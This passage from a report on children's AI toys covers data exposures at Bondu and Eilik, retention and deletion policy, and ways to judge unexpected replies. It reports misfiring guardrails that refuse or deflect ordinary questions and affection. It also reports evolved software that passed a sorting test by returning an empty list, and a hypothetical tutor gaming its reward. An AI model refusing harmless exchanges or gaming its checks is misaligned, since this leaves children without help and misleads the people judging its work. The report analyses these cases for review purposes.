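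Margolis emailed Bondu's support address at 4.43 pm on Saturday 10 January. An hour later he contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn, and at 6.44 he sent him a full report. The company took the console offline ten minutes later and fixed the reported flaws by the next day. Its engineers also found and worked on a few similar faults the researchers had not reported. Thacker praised the response. But the console stayed open for two hours after the first email, and it might have stayed open all weekend if Margolis had relied on the support address.

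Bondu checked the console's access logs and told the researchers that nobody else had got in. Only Bondu can provide the evidence for this, and Hassan asked the company to explain it. The logs could rule out earlier visitors only if they covered the whole time the console was open and included requests for individual profiles made through the second flaw, which didn't involve the console.

Thacker's account also differs from what the company had told parents:

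| Subject | What Bondu told parents | What Thacker reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recordings | Bondu doesn't keep them after converting speech to text | Bondu stored them and deleted them automatically after a set period |
| Staff access | Only core staff who need the data can see it | The whole team could, because everyone shared customer support work |
| Model provider | OpenAI doesn't receive the transcribed text | The toy used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, with prompts that included the child's profile and earlier conversations |

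The statements about sound and OpenAI come from Bondu's *Privacy Policy* (2025), and Hassan quotes the statement about staff from the company's website. Some of the differences might have innocent explanations. For example, Bondu could have run GPT-5 through another cloud company, so that OpenAI never received the text. Parents still could not have learned any of this from the policy.

In a security statement updated in March 2026, Bondu lists encryption, restricted access and regular security testing. Better checks on who was signing in would have prevented the exposure, but encrypting the stored data would not have, because the console showed readable transcripts to anyone who signed in.

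### How long to keep a conversation

Bondu's policy was to keep transcripts for as long as a family had an account and for 12 months after it closed. The toy used earlier conversations as its memory, parents could read them in the app, and support staff could use them to look up a problem. A developer investigating an unexpected reply would want them too.

How much text to keep, and for how long, depends on the use. A toy can store the fact that a child likes dinosaurs without keeping a year of transcripts. An engineer investigating why a toy mentioned a knife needs the exact words and the full prompt, but only for conversations that somebody may still complain about.

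The retention period greatly affects how many conversations an intruder can take. Suppose 1,000 toys each have ten conversations a week. After two years, a company that deletes nothing holds 1.04 million conversations, while one that deletes them after 30 days holds about 43,000. But the GoLabs panda resumed a conversation from a month earlier, and some harms take longer than that to build up, so a 30-day limit would sometimes delete the evidence.

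A company can reduce this conflict by storing the child's words separately from the technical record. That record would contain the time of each reply, the model's version, the filter's result and whether anyone received an alert, which reveal much less about a child than the conversation does. The EU's six-month minimum applies to records of events and doesn't expressly require a full transcript, so a provider might be able to keep the technical record for six months and most of the text for a few weeks. It would keep the text for longer only if a parent or teacher had raised a concern or the filter had flagged the conversation. As with sound clips in the ethical black box, the text would be lost if nobody noticed a problem in time.

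US rules on children's privacy, amended in 2025, require companies to publish a written policy on how long they keep data and when they delete it, according to BBB National Programs' *Self-Regulatory Guidelines for Children's Online Privacy Protection*. Parents can use these policies to compare toys, but the published period can still be long, as Bondu's policy shows.

### Who may read it, change it or delete it

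Support staff rarely need every child's history. A company could give an employee access to one family's records for a few hours after a parent asks for help, and log who opened them. Engineers could usually work with names removed, but the conversations may still identify a child. She may tell a toy her name, her school and where her grandmother lives, and that information stays in the text after the company removes the account details. Bondu's security statement describes its conversation data as anonymised but doesn't explain how it handles identifying information that children say aloud.

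In October 2026, security researcher Sammy Azdoufal revealed serious flaws in the servers behind Eilik and Eiliko, small companion robots made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that he found about 8.3 million readable conversations, while Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* gives The Verge's figure of 13 million. The company's software analysed conversations every night to build profiles of households, and almost 32,000 of them concerned children.

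Azdoufal could also swap the robot's language model and edit its memory without the owner knowing. In one test he made it insist that the Earth was flat. Owners who heard this would naturally blame the language model, and a transcript would seem to support them. To find the real cause, an investigator would need a record of every change to the model, instructions and memory, and who made it. That record would have to be stored where the intruder couldn't edit it, because some of Energize Lab's systems also let strangers tamper with messages. The company later apologised, closed outside access and suspended the robots' long-term memory, according to Mynet's *Türkiye'de de satılıyor! Yapay zekâlı oyuncaklarda büyük tehlike*.

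Deletion is the hardest rule to set, because the person who controls a child's data may also be the person the child needs protection from. Bondu tells parents that they can delete conversation history whenever they want. Most who do so will want privacy for their family, and it would be hard to defend making them wait or explain. But an abusive parent could use the same feature to erase what a child had told the toy. Hassan asked whether Bondu checks conversations for evidence of a crime before a parent deletes them, and whether it can recover them afterwards. Having staff read every conversation before it is deleted would take some privacy from every family that used the feature. A narrower rule would delete ordinary conversations at once and keep only those that had already triggered a serious alert. These would be stored separately until a fixed date, and a trained reviewer could see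 them but support staff could not.

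## How to decide whether an unexpected behaviour is good or bad

Developers can log what a toy said and use alerts to flag it, but a person still has to judge whether the behaviour was good or bad. This is easy when a robot suggests a roof as a place to jump from, but harder when the odd reply came from a measure meant to keep the child safe.

### When the safety reply is the problem

In November 2026, the BBC journalist Nicola Bryan put sensitive questions to My Baby Bunny, a £75 plush toy marketed for children as young as three. NDTV reports that the toy explained that a baby grows after a sperm and an egg join, and offered a simpler version. When Bryan asked what a sperm was, its answer included out-of-place advice to tell an adult or a doctor about leaking fluid. It refused to say how the sperm meets the egg, saying it couldn't help with "explicit sexual details". Bryan then asked what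 "sexual" meant, and the toy replied, "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with killing you." It told her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself.

The toy had introduced the word "sexual" one reply earlier, so a curious child could reach the same point just by asking what the refusal meant. The toy apologised when Bryan pointed out that she hadn't mentioned self-harm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'*, but few three-year-olds could have made that correction.

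The other case comes from a University of Cambridge study published in March 2026, the first systematic study of how talking AI toys may affect children up to the age of five. When a five-year-old told Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, "I love you," it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." A guardrail most likely misclassified the child's affection as a breach of the rules, but the published findings don't identify the cause.

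A company that judged its guardrails by how often they stepped in could count both replies as successes.

The Cambridge team surveyed early years educators, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. It also filmed 14 children at London children's centres as they played with the AI toy Gabbo for the first time, and interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help them talk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the toy sometimes ignored interruptions and mistook parents' voices for the child's. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard and replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

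The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch each child closely. The study shows what can go wrong but not how often. The children were new to the toy, so some of the trouble might fade with practice. The researchers had no comparison group playing with an ordinary doll, so they couldn't measure whether Gabbo made play worse.

The reply to "I love you" was plainly bad, but a reply that returned the affection might be bad too. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries about toys that affirm their friendship with children who are only starting to learn what friendship means. In an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, she uses the term "relational integrity" to mean that a toy should make clear it is a computer without feelings. The study recommends that regulators limit how far toys can affirm friendship, according to The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards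 in AI toys and a growing digital divide*. Goodacre's co-author Jenny Gibson suggested to Dezeen that the toy could explain it doesn't have feelings like the child's but still invite a hug. She said researchers would need to try such a reply with families first.

### What the official definitions leave out

*Expect the Unexpected* defines robot failure using three standards, ideal, normal and correct functioning, and a behaviour can meet one but not another. If My Baby Bunny gives a crisis message whenever someone asks about a particular word, the message is normal for the toy. If its software sends that message after every flagged question, the message is also correct by the software's own rule. It is still far from ideal, so a reviewer who calls it a failure needs to name the standard it fell short of. A log of failures would also miss cases where a robot departs from its usual routine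 and gives a better hint.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies events by harm. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards.

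Surprise plays no part in either definition, and neither requires a malfunction:

| Event | Did the developer expect it? | OECD term |
|---|---|---|
| An adult journalist hears My Baby Bunny's crisis message | Presumably not | Hazard |
| A child hears it and is too frightened to sleep for a week | Presumably not | Incident |
| A toy designed to plead with children who want to leave causes one of them lasting distress | Yes | Incident |
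| A tutor finds an explanation nobody planned, and a pupil finally understands fractions | No | None |

The OECD wrote these terms so that governments could compare harmful events, and they suit that purpose. A developer who used only these terms would miss the explanation in the last row and might accidentally remove it in the next update.

Even when the only question is harm, incidents and hazards are easy to confuse. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. Its AI-generated entry on the Kumma bear, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children*, classes the case as an incident because of "direct harm to the health and safety of children". The published conversations were with adult testers, so they are evidence of a hazard under the OECD's definition. The OECD warns users not to treat the monitor's entries as its official view.

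The OECD's reporting form also has gaps. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 items of information. Seven are mandatory, including the severity and type of harm, but the system's version, the steps to reproduce the event and whether it affected children are all optional. The 2024 paper listed reversibility and recurrence among the dimensions of harm, but neither is among the 29 items. Someone reviewing a toy's replies would want both, because a child can unlearn a misspelling, and a reply that recurs every week matters more than one that occurs once.

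### Better than planned, or only better at scoring

Researchers in digital evolution have been sorting good surprises from bad ones for decades. Their software creates many candidate programs or robot designs, scores them, keeps the best, makes small random changes to them and repeats. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected unplanned results from the field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

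Some of the results were useful. One team wanted a six-legged robot to have many different gaits, so that it could switch gaits if it damaged a leg. The team sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait could keep all six feet in the air. The software found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait was useful because it added the kind of variety the team wanted.

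Other results raised the score without accomplishing the intended task. In one experiment, software was supposed to repair a faulty program for sorting lists, and the test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The software changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

The elbow-walking robot and the empty list both score well. Someone has to remember why the developers chose that score to tell them apart. Similarly, if a company rewards its tutor for the share of pupils who get a question right on the second try, a tutor that hints at the answer a little more openly each month will keep scoring higher. Developers could detect this by testing whether pupils can answer a similar question without help, just as they could catch the sorting program by checking that its list contains numbers.

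### How children react when a toy gets it wrong

Children don't treat every error as harmful, and two children may take the same error quite differently. In Dangol and colleagues' study of three Curio toys, children usually tried to repair a conversation before giving up on it. When one girl asked Grem, one of the toys, for a story, it either stayed silent or replied, "What would you like to do today?" She shook the toy, asked whether it was awake and repeated her request before concluding, "Yeah, this thing does not work."

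The researchers also gave the children unfinished comics about toys that misbehaved and asked what would happen next. In one, a toy repeated a child's secret in front of the family. A boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin. A girl wanted an apology, left the toy alone in the playroom and decided to tell it no more secrets. In another comic, a toy told a favourite story differently the second time. The same girl kept prompting until the toy got it right, while another boy drew the toy in the ocean and labelled it "bad quality".

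Eight children who already knew the researchers imagined these reactions, so they can't show what most children would do. They suggest that some children would be willing to try again after an inconsistent story, but that a revealed secret can permanently end a child's trust. A developer who logged both as "memory error" would not record that difference.

Children reacted to correct behaviour too. One boy said it was "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". A developer checking accuracy would have passed the answer, but it didn't fit the boy's idea of what a soft toy should know.

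Parents may find these toys less alarming at home than the headlines suggest. N1's *Pitali su AI igračku za trogodišnjake što znači jedna riječ* reports that the BBC lent its two test toys to a family with three young children for a week, and the parents noticed no worrying replies. They were disappointed that one toy talked too much and the other took too long to answer. One family would probably miss a rare bad reply in a week, but it will notice the everyday faults that make children stop using a toy.

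### Six tests for a reviewer

No official scheme covers helpful, harmless and harmful surprises together. The six tests below draw on the OECD's dimensions of harm and the cases in earlier sections, but the arrangement is this report's own, and nobody has tried using all six together.

1. **Fit with the learning purpose.** Did the behaviour help with what the session was for? Gabbo told the truth when it said it couldn't open the imaginary present, but the purpose was pretend play, and the truth stopped it.
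2. **Severity and reversibility.** What is the worst that could plausibly follow, and could someone put it right? A teacher can correct a wrong date the next day. Nobody can undo a fall from a window.
3. **The learner's age.** My Baby Bunny's definition of a sperm would be unremarkable in a biology lesson for 11-year-olds. The toy is on sale for three-year-olds.
4. **Frequency and spread.** How often does it happen, and to how many learners? A verbal habit like ChatGPT's goblins is trivial once and tiresome in every reply. Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one.
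5. **Known cause.** Does anyone know why it happened? With a known cause, a developer can predict where else the behaviour will appear. Without one, even a good behaviour may vanish at the next update.
6. **A responsible teacher.** Would a careful teacher have done the same, knowing only what the robot could have known?

If a behaviour could plausibly cause serious, irreversible harm, the developer should stop it first and consider its benefits later. A reviewer shouldn't combine its benefits and harms into a single score, because a reply that teaches fractions brilliantly but also tells a child where to find matches would still score quite well.

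Ranking faults by frequency can also give different priorities from ranking them by severity. Suppose a company has 10,000 toys that each hold one conversation a day, each with a different child. If the toys brush off a child's feelings in one conversation in 50, this affects 200 children a day. If they give a dangerous instruction in one conversation in a million, this reaches one child about every 100 days. The company should block the dangerous instruction immediately, even with a crude filter, but its engineers should spend more time on the brush-off than its low severity suggests.

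The comparison with a teacher has limits. A teacher can see a child's face. A robot can practise the same word 50 times, which few teachers would do, and the child may benefit. So developers should review a behaviour that fails only this test rather than ban it automatically.

### Four replies put to the tests

The replies in this table are all real. TalBot, the guessing-game robot, gave the first after its software transcribed the child's "tigel" as "dig". Grok, Curio's toy rocket, answered "my favorite candy is you" when teased about having chocolate on its face. Gabbo gave the third reply in response to "I'm sad". Grem gave the last when the BBC asked whether Father Christmas exists. According to Nigerian Tribune's *‘I can’t help you kill yourself’*, the toy said that some people think he is real in the joy he brings, and that "the fun part is deciding what you believe".

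| Test | TalBot on "tigel" | Grok on the chocolate | Gabbo on "I'm sad" | Grem on Father Christmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning purpose | Supplied the word the child was trying to say | No effect | Cut off a chance to talk about a feeling | Invites thought, but on a question many parents want to answer |
| Severity and reversibility | Slight; an adult can correct a mistake | Slight | Mild if a parent is nearby, worse if the child is alone | Slight, but a child who stops believing rarely starts again |
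| Age | Suits a child still learning to pronounce words | Children of 6 to 11 found it funny | A three-year-old may not try again | Fine at ten, risky at four |
| Frequency and spread | One reported case | Warm replies to teasing were common | Other remarks about feelings also went unanswered | Unknown |
| Known cause | Probably the clue in the prompt | Probably a failure to recognise teasing | Mishearing | Unknown |
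| Responsible teacher | Yes | Might laugh along | No | Many would say "ask at home" |
| Verdict | Helpful | Harmless | Harmful | Disputed |

TalBot's verdict holds only if the robot doesn't also praise children who really do say "dig", which its developers should check.

Grok's reply is harmless alone, but Dangol and colleagues see a problem in the pattern. The toys answered insults with warmth and apologies, and some children grew harsher. One boy said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, which the toy once misheard as "killing rocks". The researchers suspect that a toy that never objects may teach young children that any behaviour is acceptable. The study didn't follow the children afterwards, so this concern is untested. It is still a good reason to review a sample of such replies together, because a reviewer who saw only the chocolate joke would pass it.

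Calling Gabbo's reply harmful is a judgement about one moment. The Cambridge researchers write only that it may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. Under the OECD's terms, a cautious reviewer might call it a hazard, because nobody measured any lasting effect. The label matters little to developers, because the cause is partly known, the toy is meant for children of about that age, and a better reply would take almost no effort. When the speech recogniser is unsure what a child said, the toy could ask the child to repeat it before changing the subject.

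### Who gets to decide

Better logs wouldn't settle the dispute over Grem's answer, because people disagree about whether it was a good answer, not about the facts. A developer may like it because it avoids both lying and spoiling a child's Christmas. A parent whose four-year-old believes in Father Christmas may think it strongly hints that he isn't real, while a parent whose family doesn't celebrate Christmas may find nothing wrong with it.

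*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) describes interviews with ten American parents, who also responded to storyboards of two borderline cases. Its account of what is appropriate covers the AI's design and behaviour, the child's freedom to lead, the protections parents want and each family's circumstances. The sample is too small to represent American parents in general, but it is enough to show that a developer can't settle every such question with one rule for all homes.

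*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, which presents the consultation with the early years sector, found that professionals could see a role for AI toys in language and communication but thought social roles such as friendship inappropriate. Some of the children in the Cambridge study hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it. A toy that says "I'm your friend" might therefore please children and sales staff but worry nursery teachers.

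Each group also notices different things. The developer can see whether a reply occurred once or 10,000 times, which people in the room with the robot can't. A teacher may know that a pupil has been stuck on the same mistake since September. A parent may know that a cheerful joke about ghosts went wrong because the child's grandfather died last month. Children know whether they were confused or bored, and the Cambridge drawings and the comics are ways to ask them that don't depend on how well a five-year-old can explain things.

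It makes sense to collect reviewers' verdicts separately before anyone discusses them, and to look beyond the overall rate of agreement, which can be high even when reviewers often disagree about which replies are bad. Suppose a developer and a teacher each review 100 replies and each flag ten as bad. If they agree on 90 of the 100, they flagged only five of the same replies, and each passed five that the other thought bad. Their discussion can then focus on the ten replies they disagreed on.

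When people disagree about whether a behaviour is dangerous, developers should adopt the stricter view until someone produces evidence against it. For disagreements about family beliefs, a setting for parents will often work better than a company ruling, so Grem could ask parents at setup how to handle Father Christmas. Parents' control still needs limits, because an abusive parent might want a toy that never tells a child to seek help.

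### What to do before the verdict is in

Some reviews take weeks, and the toy keeps talking in the meantime, so developers have to choose whether to leave the behaviour on or switch it off during the review.

A rough calculation can make that choice more explicit. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is bad, *H* the harm it would do during the review if it is bad, and *B* the benefit learners would lose if it is good and the developer suspends it. Suspending it is better when

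*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the possible harm is nine times as large as the possible benefit, the developer should suspend the behaviour once the chance that it is bad passes 10%. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. Nobody can measure *H* and *B* precisely for a child's feelings, and the formula shouldn't be used to argue away a possible serious injury. It is useful because two reviewers who disagree can find out whether they differ about the odds or about what is at stake.

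Suspending a behaviour can be dangerous. If the makers of My Baby Bunny removed the crisis message after the BBC's test, a child in real danger might get a cheerful change of subject, as the three-year-old who talked to Gabbo did. A narrower stopgap would remove the sentence about killing but keep the advice to find a trusted adult. The toy could also ask a simple question, such as whether the child is all right, before it mentions the emergency services. The makers would then have to test the new version on real disclosures as well as innocent questions.

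While a reply is under review, developers should label its log entry "undecided", add the reviewers' names and a deadline for their decision, and keep the reply out of any training data. The NAO robot in Plymouth appears to have learned from unanswered proposals as though its teacher had approved them, and a language model trained on undecided replies could learn a bad habit in the same way.

The developer should tell the parents and teachers who reported the behaviour what it has changed for now and what it still doesn't know. *Expect the Unexpected* cites earlier research in which warning people about a robot's imperfections improved their opinion of the robot and the service after a failure. If the review date passes without a decision, the restriction should stay in place and a more senior person should take over the review, so that a behaviour isn't allowed just because a busy team forgot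 about it.
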